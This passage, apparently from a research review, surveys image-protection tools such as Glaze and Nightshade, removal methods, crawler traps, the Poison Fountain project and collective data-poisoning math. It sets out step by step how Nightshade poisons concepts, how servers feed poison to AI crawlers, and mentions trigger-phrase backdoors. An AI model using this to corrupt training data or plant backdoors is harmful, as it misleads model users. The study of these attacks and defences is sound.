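Glaze protects an artist only if it has altered much of the small set of pictures a copyist trains on. A general-purpose generator trains on hundreds of millions of pictures, and one artist supplies almost none of them. The same laboratory built Nightshade to work against these larger models. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) begin by observing that a huge dataset contains rather little about any one thing. They counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million image-caption pairs. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000 pictures. "Dragon" appeared in 0.049% and "alien" in 0.0087%. An attacker who wants to corrupt a model's pictures of dragons therefore has to compete only with the training pictures of dragons and closely related subjects.

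The crudest attack is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. With 1,000 such pairs in the training data, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. But software that checks captions against pictures caught 89% of the false pairs, and a person would catch them at a glance. Nightshade tries to get the same effect from pairs that look correct:

1. The supplier picks a concept to corrupt (dog) and an unrelated destination (cat).
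2. From a collection of real dog pictures with captions, Nightshade ranks the captions by how closely a text encoder associates them with the word "dog". It then samples at random from the top 5,000, so that a defender can't simply repeat the selection.
3. An open image generator draws "a photo of a cat" many times. These drawings serve as anchors and are never published.
4. For each real dog picture, Nightshade computes a perturbation that moves its features towards those of one anchor.
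5. The supplier posts the perturbed dog pictures with their honest captions.

The objective has the same form as Glaze's:

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α × max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here F is the feature extractor, *x* the real dog picture, *a* the cat anchor, and the limit *p* is slightly looser at 0.07. The important change is that Nightshade's target is a different subject, while Glaze's is the same scene in another style. A person who checks the file sees a dog with a matching caption, but the model trains on the word "dog" together with the features of a cat.

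Using generated anchors also makes each poisoned picture more effective. Real photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose, lighting and caption, so they push the model's weights in partly conflicting directions. The anchors all show cats typical of the generator's output, and the captions are all strongly about dogs, so the poisoned pairs push the weights in the same direction. When the team used Glaze's perturbations instead, they needed about 800 pictures, only slightly fewer than the crude attack required.

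### What the Nightshade study measured

Shan and colleagues attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) in four models. They trained one small model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs. The other three were Stable Diffusion 2, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), then the newest Stable Diffusion model. These were already trained, and the team trained them further on 100,000 clean pairs plus the poison. An attack counted as successful when a classifier did not recognise the requested concept in the generated picture. With clean models, the classifier failed to recognise the concept less than 8% of the time. The team also had 185 people rate pictures.

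The paper's best-known claim is that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures can "completely control" a prompt in SDXL. The detailed results are strong but fall slightly short of that. Across the four models, 50 poisoned pictures gave success rates of 70 to 80%. On SDXL, 100 gave 85% and 200 gave 96%. Many of the generated images that still showed the right subject were flawed, such as dogs with six legs. With 50 poisoned pictures, raters found only 20% of these images usable. The attack also worked when the supplier had computed the perturbations on a different model from the developer's, where 200 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of at least 72%.

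The SDXL figure applies to continued training, which makes the small number less surprising. SDXL had already seen about a million pictures related to each concept, but the new batch had only 100,000 image-caption pairs. If 0.1% of its captions mentioned dogs, the share given in the paper, the batch held about 100 dog pictures, roughly as many as the poisoned ones. The supplier therefore had to outweigh only the dog pictures in the new batch, rather than all those SDXL had seen before. Developers often continue training existing models, so the scenario is realistic. The effect also faded slowly. After training on 500 poisoned pictures and then another 200,000 clean pairs of all kinds, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

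For models trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures on the same topic, at about 2 for every 100. The gibberish backdoor in text showed no such dependence on the amount of clean data. If that ratio holds, a model trained on a million clean pictures of a concept would take 20,000 poisoned ones to attack, although the team had no means of testing a model of that size. With 2% poison, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time in these tests, whereas a model that simply reproduced the proportions in its data would have produced about 2% wrong pictures.

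### Why the damage spreads

A developer who learned that "dog" was poisoned would gain little by replacing the word with "big puppy" in users' prompts. The generator represents every prompt as a point in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together, and it uses the same weights to draw "dog", "puppy" and "husky". Training that changes its pictures for one word therefore also changes its pictures for nearby words. The table gives the results for SDXL, with distance measured in that space.

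| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 pictures | Success with 300 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The error in the last row is no higher than that of a clean model. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) reports the same kind of spread in a separate attack by other researchers and traces it to the similarity between concepts. The damage can also spread between prompts with different wording. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled "a painting by Michael Whelan", a prompt that names a fantasy illustrator but is far from "fantasy art" in the text space, perhaps because the model learned both from similar pictures.

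Attacks on many separate concepts can together damage a whole model. When the team poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 pictures each, even images prompted with "a person" or "a seashell" were noticeably worse, and the model scored below a 2017 image generator on standard quality measures. At 500 concepts the output resembled noise. Later work calls this collapse "implosion", and *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) attributes it to conflicting evidence about which words go with which images. But the 25,000 pictures used to poison 250 concepts were a fifth of all the images in that round of training. Independent artists are very unlikely to reach such a share of a commercial dataset, so the result is weak evidence about whether Nightshade could ruin a whole generator in practice, and the attack on a single concept is the more plausible threat.

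### Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and PhotoGuard

Three other tools add similar perturbations for different purposes. *Mist* (2023) is the most similar to Glaze. It is meant to prevent both fine-tuning on an artist's work and image-to-image use, in which someone gives a finished model a picture and asks for a variation. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) protects people instead of styles. DreamBooth is a fine-tuning method that teaches a model a person's face from a few photographs, and Anti-DreamBooth is meant to degrade the resulting portraits. It still worked when two of the four photographs were unprotected, but less well when three were. PhotoGuard, from *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), is mainly meant to stop an already trained model from editing a particular picture, for instance by making the picture's features resemble those of a plain grey image.

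Two recent studies tested these tools against fine-tuning and reached different conclusions about PhotoGuard. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the work of 20 artists and measured how closely the output matched each artist's style. Qiu and colleagues computed their perturbations on the same model, but used FID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures, and averaged their results over faces, objects and art.

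| Protection | Style similarity in Park and colleagues (lower is better) | FID in Qiu and colleagues (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.379 | – |
| Random noise | – | 22 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.254 | 32 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.324 | 69 |
| Mist | 0.263 | 143 |
| Glaze | – | 139 |
| Nightshade | – | 141 |

PhotoGuard is the best of the three tools tested in one column and barely better than random noise in the other. The two teams allowed different amounts of perturbation and may have used different versions of PhotoGuard, and either could explain the gap. Artists therefore shouldn't rely much on a ranking from a single benchmark. Glaze and Mist look similar in the second column, and Nightshade matches them at a task it wasn't designed for. All three did much worse against editing, with FIDs of around 50.

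Protection also varies widely between pictures, which averages don't show. Kang and colleagues protected 300 artworks with six methods, including PhotoGuard but not Glaze, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each artwork separately. They counted a picture as protected if at least about half of the imitations no longer had the original's style or were too distorted to use. When every picture got the same method and strength, 18% failed this test on one measure of style. Among the quarter that were hardest to protect, 48% failed. Pictures that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others, so switching tools wouldn't reliably help their owners.

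### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL are all old models, and the original success rates of Glaze and Nightshade reflect the models available at the time. Many recent systems use a diffusion transformer instead of the U-Net in those older models. *Copying As Defense* (2026) calls protection "a moving target" partly for this reason. Researchers can compute perturbations for the newer design, as *BlurGuard* (2025) does for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but perturbations computed on older models may not work on it. Kang and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for FLUX and Qwen-Image.

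The clearest results on current commercial systems concern editing. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) tested PhotoGuard and several successors on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. The perturbations were computed on a small open FLUX model and degraded that model's output, but none of the methods gave effective protection on the three commercial systems. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports that edits of protected pictures sometimes followed the prompt more closely, so a perturbation can even help the person editing the picture.

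Nasery and colleagues had more success with an indirect approach. They altered harmless pictures so that the systems' safety filters classified them as forbidden content, and the commercial editors then refused over 88% of requests. However, this doesn't prevent a developer from training on the pictures unless it runs similar filters on its training data.

These failures show that a perturbation can work well on the model used to compute it and hardly at all on a commercial one. They don't establish that Glaze or Nightshade would fail too, because the test included neither tool and both are designed to affect models trained on the altered images. Nobody appears to have repeated the Nightshade experiment on a current generator. Only a commercial model's developer could properly repeat it on that model, because the experiment requires control of the training data.

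### What the download figures mean

Glaze came out in March 2023, and by June its developers had counted more than 740,000 downloads. Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. The project's website, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, now offers Glaze 2.2, which supports recent graphics cards.

These download numbers show strong interest among artists, but they don't measure how many protected pictures are online. Someone who installs Glaze on two computers and later updates both may account for four downloads, and someone else may try it once and never post the result. A protected picture must also get through crawling and filtering to reach a training set. Shan and colleagues expect that most Nightshade pictures never will, so they tried to make each one highly potent.

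Nightshade also depends on many poisoned images targeting the same concept. If artists posted 100,000 poisoned pictures spread evenly over 10,000 concepts, each concept would get ten, well below the numbers that worked in the experiments. The developers suggest that image owners could coordinate. In their example, Disney poisons its pictures of Cinderella and agrees with other companies on who targets "mermaid".

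Glaze needs no such coordination, but it can't protect pictures that copyists already have. Over 40% of the surveyed artists with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their current total each year. If they protected all their new work, about a fifth of their online work would be protected after one year, slightly less than the lowest share the Glaze study tested.

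## Whether image protection survives removal and retraining

An artist has to choose a perturbation before posting a picture and can't change it in copies already downloaded. A copyist can keep the file for years and try new removal tools and training methods on it. Even if the artist replaces the picture with a better protected version, the old one may survive in a web archive. As Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) put it in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, the defender "has only one chance". The protection fails if the copyist finds even one removal tool or training method that gets around it, including those developed after the picture was posted.

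### A test of simple removal methods

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against a copyist with ordinary skills. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, at the strongest settings. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures, first without countermeasures and then with each of four removal methods. Most of these methods clean a picture before training by adding random noise, having another image model redraw it, or both. This tends to disrupt the fine pattern of the perturbation while preserving what a viewer sees. The most successful methods used only techniques that already existed when the protection tools came out.

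Paid online raters compared pairs of imitations, one from a model trained on an artist's protected pictures and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected pictures. Five raters judged each pair, in separate surveys for style and image quality. Raters would prefer the imitation based on protected pictures about 50% of the time if removal worked perfectly, and almost never if protection worked perfectly.

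The best removal method had a median score above 40% against all three tools. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues) had criticised an earlier removal method, partly because it had little effect on artists the base model did not already know. The newer method does not seem to have this weakness, since it did about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

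Hönig and colleagues also report that a copyist who tries all four methods and keeps the best result does better than one who trains on unprotected art. This comparison favours the first copyist because it sets the raters' pick of four attempts against a single attempt. The score of just over 40% is a fairer measure, and it suggests that imitations from cleaned pictures were slightly worse than those from unprotected ones, but still close enough to worry an artist.

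Glaze also did worse than expected when the copyist took no countermeasures. Raters preferred the imitation made from protected pictures 30% of the time, whereas the original Glaze results imply at most 10%. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to small differences between the standard public fine-tuning script they used and the Glaze team's script, and artists cannot control which script a copyist uses.

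The study was small, and its raters were not artists. Most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that would show the limits of these tools. Hönig and colleagues argue that the judgment of non-artists still matters because they may be the art's buyers. Protection also varied widely between artists. Removal was least successful for artists whose style the model copied poorly even from unprotected pictures.

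### The reply and Glaze 2.1

The Glaze team confirmed that the best removal method largely removed version 1's protection and had some effect on version 2.0. The team compared the method to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a model fill in the holes, which destroys some of the artist's own detail along with the perturbation. By this account, flat, smooth styles such as cartoons are the most vulnerable, while a heavily textured painting loses much of its style when cleaned.

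The team first tested its own version of the method, then acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better images. The raters' scores for image quality were also close to their scores for style, so cleaning did little damage on average, but serious damage to one painter's textures might not show in an average over ten artists.

Glaze 2.1, released in response, is designed to resist this method. The team offered sample images as evidence but did not report a user study. According to the Glaze website, the tool has little or no effect on styles that the base model already knows, such as impressionism and some popular kinds of anime. Artists can reprocess their pictures with each new version, but Hönig and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect copies that someone has already saved.

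### How LightShed recognises a perturbation

Because protection tools are freely available, anyone can use them to produce as many before-and-after pairs as they like. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used such examples to train a program that finds and removes perturbations. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how it works:

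1. The first half of the network learns to discard the picture's subject, and the second half learns to reconstruct only the perturbation. For an unprotected picture, the reconstruction should be nearly blank.
2. The program measures the entropy of the reconstruction, which is roughly how varied its values are. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the picture as protected.
3. It subtracts the reconstruction from the flagged picture.

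The last step is

x_clean = x − δ̂

where *x* is the posted file and δ̂ is the network's estimate of the perturbation. The estimate can be accurate because each tool's perturbations follow regular patterns, which are easier to learn than the enormous variety of pictures they are added to. Less regular perturbations might be harder to recognise.

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and did not flag any unprotected ones. At this rate, about 50 of every 250,000 Nightshade pictures would go undetected, probably spread over too many concepts to corrupt any of them. The researchers also tested LightShed on other tools, including Glaze and Mist, and found that a single trained model could recognise several kinds of perturbation.

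Detecting a perturbation is easier than restoring the picture. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also removed Nightshade's perturbations effectively, but Pleimling and colleagues got poor results with it on Mist. Pleimling's group used LightShed to clean protected photographs of cats, had a model learn "cat" from them, and showed the generated images to 15 people. In over 85% of cases, the raters preferred images from unprotected photographs to images from the cleaned ones. The raters did not clearly prefer images from unprotected photographs to images from photographs that still had Mist's protection. Mist therefore seems to have done little in this test, and LightShed may have added damage of its own.

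The LightShed team shares its code only on request and for research. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers want to warn artists and encourage better tools. Restricting access may do little to slow people who copy protected art, since general-purpose image models can now also remove the protection.

### Removal and protection in 2026

Pleimling and colleagues found that general-purpose image-to-image models, which turn one picture into another, weakened six kinds of protection across eight case studies without being adapted to any of them. These protections included watermarks and tools that protect faces. The test most relevant to artists used 19 Van Gogh pictures protected with Mist. With the protection intact, a classifier ranked Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the imitations. That share rose to 48.2% with an earlier, specialised removal method and to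 74.6% with the general-purpose model. However, Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess for only 4.1%, so the general-purpose model may have recovered the style only partly.

More capable image models were generally better at removing protection. This is a problem for artists because better models will be available next year to remove the protection from images posted today. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make protection more resistant by including the removal model when calculating the perturbation. With a tool that protects faces, the protection survived on only about three of the 17 pictures they tried (17%).

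*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) also reports that cleaning Mist-protected art by three artists made it possible to copy their styles again. The cleaning model can differ from the one used to compute the perturbation.

But cleaning doesn't always succeed. In a study of 300 artworks, Kang and colleagues applied the redrawing method that had worked best for Hönig and colleagues. They required about half of the imitations to fail for an artwork to count as protected. With the strongest perturbation they tested, which could change each colour value by up to 7% of its range, the best single protection method still protected between 47% and 55% of the artworks after redrawing. Ordinary JPEG compression weakened the protection much less.

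Kang and colleagues also built a program that predicts, before an artist posts a picture, whether any of the available methods will protect it. On one measure of style, it warned that protection would fail against the strong cleaning method for 48% of the artworks. Protection held for a third of these anyway, compared with 74% of the others. The program partly addresses Hönig and colleagues' complaint that artists cannot check how vulnerable their work is.

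VOID, a newer protection by Qiu and colleagues, damages the picture's structure as a model represents it, which is meant to make the protection survive removal. The team tested it against countermeasures using FID, where a higher score means stronger protection. VOID scored 317 against SDEdit, which adds noise to a picture and redraws it, and 417 against fine-tuning. Its score was much lower against a removal method called DiffShortcut, though still above 113. The team also tried to overcome the protection by retraining the model, and reports that this was resource-intensive and did not produce usable imitations.

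These results are promising, but they come from VOID's developers. The developers of Glaze and Mist also reported that their tools survived upscaling, a common way of cleaning pictures, but Hönig and colleagues then defeated both tools with a slightly modified version of upscaling. A test of VOID by a team trying to break it would be more informative.

### An independent comparison without removal

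Many copyists may not try to remove the protection, so how well the tools work when it is left in place also matters. In *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, Januseva and Zarina (2025) compared Glaze, Nightshade and Mist on 20 unpublished digital drawings by Januseva. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the unprotected drawings and on seven protected versions. In a survey, 45 artists and 26 non-artists rated how closely the imitations resembled the originals and said whether they would accept each protection for published work.

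| Protection | Similarity of imitations to the originals | Respondents who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – |
| Glaze, default | 51% | 38% |
| Glaze, high | 28% | 61% |
| Nightshade | 47% | 45% |
| Nightshade and Glaze | 43% | 48% |
| Mist, low | 33% | 76% |
| Mist, default | 17% | 79% |
| Mist, high | 9% | 49% |

Mist did best by a wide margin, and Glaze at its default setting barely helped. Respondents who rejected default Glaze mostly thought it protected too little, while those who rejected Mist at its highest setting mostly objected to the visible pattern. The comparison is unfair to Glaze, whose developers say it works less well on smooth illustrations like these, and even less fair to Nightshade, which is designed to corrupt a concept in a large model. The imitations of unprotected pictures were also mediocre, so protection had less room to make them worse. The researchers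 did not test removal, so Mist's lead is weak evidence of how it would fare against a copyist who cleans the pictures first.

The study also shows why automatic measures of style should be used cautiously. By one measure, imitations from Nightshade-protected drawings were slightly closer to the originals than those from unprotected drawings, but people rated them 11 percentage points lower. Qiu and colleagues rely on automatic measures for VOID. Kang and colleagues also use them, but had five people set the passing scores.

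### The case for imperfect protection

The Glaze team accepts that protection will sometimes fail and compares it to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. Hönig and colleagues reply that weak protection can leave artists worse off, because they may post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

For many artists, however, the alternative is to post the same work unprotected. Of the artists Januseva and Zarina surveyed, 80% published online and two thirds did nothing to protect their pictures. Illustrators often find work by posting online. The Latvian illustrator Paula Bobrova, for example, got a job on the film *Flow* after its makers found her on Instagram. For artists who need to post their work, weak protection does little harm beyond the time it takes and some loss of image quality. The danger that Hönig and colleagues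 describe is greater for artists who can keep their best work offline.

One argument for imperfect protection is that it makes copying slower and more expensive. The added time and expense are small for a copyist with 20 pictures. Januseva and Zarina needed two to three hours per picture to apply Glaze on a computer without a suitable graphics card, so protection can take much longer than removal. The expense may matter more to a developer with hundreds of millions of pictures. Suppose cleaning takes one second per picture on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour. Cleaning 600 million pictures would then take about 167,000 hours and cost roughly $330,000. A large company could afford this, but a small one might prefer to drop any pictures it detects as protected.

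Another argument is that protection deters casual copyists, who won't bother to clean pictures. The evidence partly supports this. Without countermeasures, Glaze made imitations worse in most comparisons by Hönig and colleagues, and Mist had a large effect in the Latvian survey. But nobody appears to have measured whether copyists give up.

Casual copyists may not need to train a model themselves, because one skilled person can remove the protection from an artist's images, train a model on them and share it. Januseva and Zarina describe a model on the sharing site CivitAI that imitates the comic artist Evan Stanley. People had downloaded it almost a thousand times and used it to generate over 62,000 images.

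The strongest argument for protecting images may be that it can lead developers to discard them. Many artists only want to stay out of the training data, and a detector like LightShed could even help them, because a developer that can recognise protected pictures can drop them instead of cleaning them. The perturbation then works as a "do not train" label, even if it no longer confuses the model. Another tool, ArtShield, is designed to get pictures discarded. It adds an invisible watermark like those that image generators put on their own output, so that software that filters out AI-generated pictures will also reject the artist's work.

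Both approaches depend on what developers choose to do, and there is little public information about whether they discard flagged pictures, clean them or ignore them. Excluding pictures also doesn't stop an individual from saving them by hand and fine-tuning a model on them. Only four of the 45 artists in the survey reported using Glaze and two Nightshade, although the tools have a combined 8.8 million downloads.

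### What happens when an artist's work is missing

A developer would lose little by leaving out one artist's work, according to a study that Zheng Dai and David Gifford published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. They asked how much a generated image would change if the training data had not included a particular picture, or any of an artist's work.

Measuring how much a training picture influenced a generated image normally requires training a new model without each picture being tested. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how Dai and Gifford instead built generators from many small parts, each trained on a different slice of the data. To remove a picture's influence, they switch off the parts trained on it, then generate the image again and measure the difference.

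For a generated image *x*, let *x*₋ᵢ be the version made without item *i*, which can be a single picture or an artist's complete work. The largest change that any one omission causes is

R = maxᵢ d(x, x₋ᵢ)

where *d* is a measure of the difference between two images. Dai and Gifford call *R* the counterfactual radius. They trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and just over 160,000 images and found that the radius shrank as the number of training images *N* grew, roughly as

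R ≈ C × N^(−k)

with positive constants *C* and *k*. If *k* were 0.5, for example, a training set 100 times larger would make the largest change ten times smaller.

*‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an example in which the training data contained public-domain work by 744 artists. The researchers generated an image, then made 744 more versions, each omitting a different artist's work. In large datasets, no single omission changed the image significantly.

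The unusual design could have diluted each picture's influence, so the researchers also trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale and found the same trend. The trend also held when they removed a fixed share of the data instead of a fixed number of pictures. Commercial generators train on sets thousands of times larger than the largest one tested, so applying the result to them means extrapolating far beyond the data.

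If the trend continues, an artist who withdraws from a huge training set will have almost no effect on what the model produces. A developer would then lose little by honouring requests for exclusion, but one artist would also have little bargaining power when threatening to withdraw. Exclusion might not prevent imitation either. Asked about David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*, Dai said that a model trained without Hockney's work might still produce something similar if parodies or glimpses of the painting remained in the data, though he called such scenarios speculative.

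None of this applies to a copyist who fine-tunes a model only on 20 pictures by one artist, because without those pictures the copyist has nothing to train on.

The result also doesn't show that poisoned pictures are harmless. Removing two of every 100 ordinary pictures of a dog would probably change a model very little, because thousands of similar ones can take their place. But in the original experiments, adding two Nightshade pictures for every 100 clean ones could corrupt a topic, because they push the model in a direction that ordinary pictures don't.

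If a backdoor makes a model misbehave only after a secret phrase, removing the poisoned examples would not change any of its ordinary output. The measured radius for those images would be close to zero, even though they completely determined what the model did after the phrase. Dai and Gifford removed natural data, so measuring this kind of influence would require applying their method to poisoned training sets, with prompts aimed at the poisoned concept.

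### Damage to commercial models

No public evidence shows that Glaze, Nightshade or a similar tool has damaged a deployed commercial image generator. Users would probably have noticed if a popular generator had started drawing cats when they asked for dogs, so damage on the scale of the laboratory experiments seems unlikely. A smaller effect on a rarely requested concept could go unnoticed. Developers have little reason to announce such problems, and they can test a model before release and return to an earlier version if they find a fault. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether poisoned pictures failed to reach the training data, had no effect, or caused damage that a developer repaired before release.

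## Traps and coordinated poisoning by website owners and users

An artist who uses Glaze wants to stop models from copying their style. Some website owners and forum users aim more broadly to make language models worse for everyone, or at least to make scraping the web more expensive. They share their methods openly, so anyone with a website or a Reddit account can join in.

Website owners and users who set traps or coordinate poisoning still seem to be a small group. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities about AI and found 3,312 that proposed or discussed a practical measure against AI. Only 151 of these concerned data poisoning and 64 crawler traps, while Glaze and Nightshade each came up more than 400 times.

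### Poison Fountain

The best-known project is Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026. On its website, the members cite Geoffrey Hinton's warning that machine intelligence threatens humanity and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider claimed in *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the insider called the project a weapon and said it was needed because nobody can now stop the technology from spreading. The motive differs from that of most artists, who object to the use of their work without consent.

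A website owner can take part by hiding links to the poisoned data in ordinary pages, or by changing the web server's settings:

1. The owner adds a rule that picks out requests from AI crawlers.
2. When such a request arrives, the server fetches newly generated text or code from Poison Fountain.
3. The server sends this to the crawler as if it were one of the site's own pages. Human visitors still see the normal site.

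Owners who take part let a stranger decide what their sites serve to crawlers, because the developer can change the poison at any time without the owners doing anything. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and had three people check 322 of them. They found at least one fault in 68%, with similar rates for code and text. One program was supposed to save a list if it existed and an empty value otherwise, but did the reverse. A fluent sports report described a game by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist.

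Nobody knows how many sites use Poison Fountain. The developer wrote more than half of the posts on the project's Reddit forum, which suggests that few other people are deeply involved. Across all the Reddit communities they studied, Zhang and colleagues found eight public addresses that people had described as serving generated content to crawlers, one of which was an independent Poison Fountain site. The true number could be much higher, because site owners have good reason to keep quiet about their traps. Common Crawl had no record of the independent site, but it stored 14 documents from the developer's own feed in the first half of 2026.

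There is also no published test of a model trained on this material. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project was inspired by research on how little poison an attack needs. But the 250-document experiment taught models to react to one trigger phrase, and Poison Fountain's documents share no trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that 98% of the responses they collected were unique. This variety prevents software from discarding them as duplicates, but it probably also makes them less effective, because a particular misuse of a programming function may appear only once, while thousands of legitimate programs use the function correctly.

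### Crawler traps

A crawler trap, or tarpit, is a set of generated pages that link to more generated pages without end. It is mainly meant to waste the crawler's time and bandwidth. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, writes its pages with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on what followed the previous words in a sample text. The text looks plausible for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole. Nepenthes also sends each page very slowly to keep the crawler waiting. Iocaine, another free tool, sits in front of an existing website and gives crawlers pages of titles, random words and links, with no article text.

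The internet company Cloudflare offers its customers a similar trap called AI Labyrinth, which sends suspected crawlers into a maze of realistic AI-generated pages. Cloudflare, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning*, explains that blocking a crawler can backfire by alerting its operator. The pages are meant to be irrelevant to the site rather than false, so AI Labyrinth is designed to waste a crawler's resources, not to corrupt a model.

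Traps work on a crawler that follows every link. Zhang and colleagues sent one into a local copy of Iocaine and into an ordinary website with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests. A commercial crawler could avoid most of this waste by limiting how many pages it takes from each site. There are no public figures on how much time the large AI companies lose to traps.

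Trap pages could also harm a model if they reached its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they would get that far by running samples through copies of three public filtering systems, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. The table shows the share of pages that passed.

| Pages | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
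| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The filters reject most trap pages, but they also reject most of the ordinary web, partly because they keep only English text. They check a page's form but not whether its content is true. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and that rule excludes an even larger share of the real technical documentation.

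Small changes to a trap's pages can greatly change how many pass a training-data filter. One blogger's trap produced pages that passed FineWeb's filters 69.1% of the time. When researchers rebuilt its page format with their own nonsense text, 91.9% of the pages passed. When they removed the full stop at the end of each paragraph, only 16.4% did. A trap designed to waste crawlers' time can therefore also supply harmful text, even if its owner doesn't intend it to.

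Code is even harder to filter. The filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code, let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's faulty code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. However, these filters work on files from public repositories, not web pages, so somebody would first have to upload the faulty code to a repository. A tool called Slopinator already does this automatically.

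The best evidence that trap output reaches real training data is a single page. Zhang and colleagues searched two of the 2025 crawls in the released FineWeb dataset, which together contain more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze in those crawls, and one made it into FineWeb. It includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". One such page will not damage a model, but others could get in the same way.

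### Stories planted by forum users

Other activists write false stories themselves and post them where search-connected assistants will find them. A Reddit community devoted to poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members write in the first person because AI systems seem to favour personal accounts.

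In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers falsely reported that Vice President Vance had died of rabies and that President Trump had caught it from him and died too. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes this partly to the Reddit community r/poisonai, where Vance's death from rabies was a running joke, and partly to the AI system combining its sources poorly. The subject was close to a data void, since news organisations rarely publish articles to confirm that a politician is still alive.

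The planted text clearly affected an AI answer, but it did so through retrieval, so this case is not evidence that the activists damaged a model.

### How a small group can steer a model

A group can have much more influence if its members all plant the same pattern in their data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group has to be. In their main example, freelancers upload résumés to a job platform, which trains a program to label each résumé with skills. The group's members add an unusual mark to their résumés and label them all "database administrator". They succeed if the program later gives that label to any résumé with the mark.

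For a program that learns perfectly from its data, *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the result as

S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ × (1 − α)/α

where

- S(α) is the group's success rate, the chance that a newly marked résumé gets the chosen label;
- α is the share of the training data that the group controls;
- ξ is the signal's frequency without the group, meaning the share of ordinary résumés that already look like marked ones.

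The reasoning is similar to that behind the earlier formula for planted beliefs. A perfect learner gives each kind of marked résumé the label that it most often has in the data. The group can fail only on the kinds for which other people's résumés are at least as common as its own. Other people's marked-looking résumés make up (1 − α) × ξ of all the data and the group's make up α, so the failure rate is at most (1 − α) × ξ / α.

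Suppose 100 freelancers take part on a platform with 25,000 résumés, so that α is 0.004, and the mark occurs naturally in one résumé in 5,000, so that ξ is 0.0002. Then

S ≥ 1 − 0.0002 × 0.996/0.004 ≈ 0.95

The group is guaranteed at least 95% success with 0.4% of the data. If the mark occurred naturally in 1% of résumés, the formula would give a negative number, so the group would have no guarantee. A single freelancer with the rare mark would have no guarantee either.

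Real programs do not learn perfectly. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, give a more general bound, which for a single group becomes

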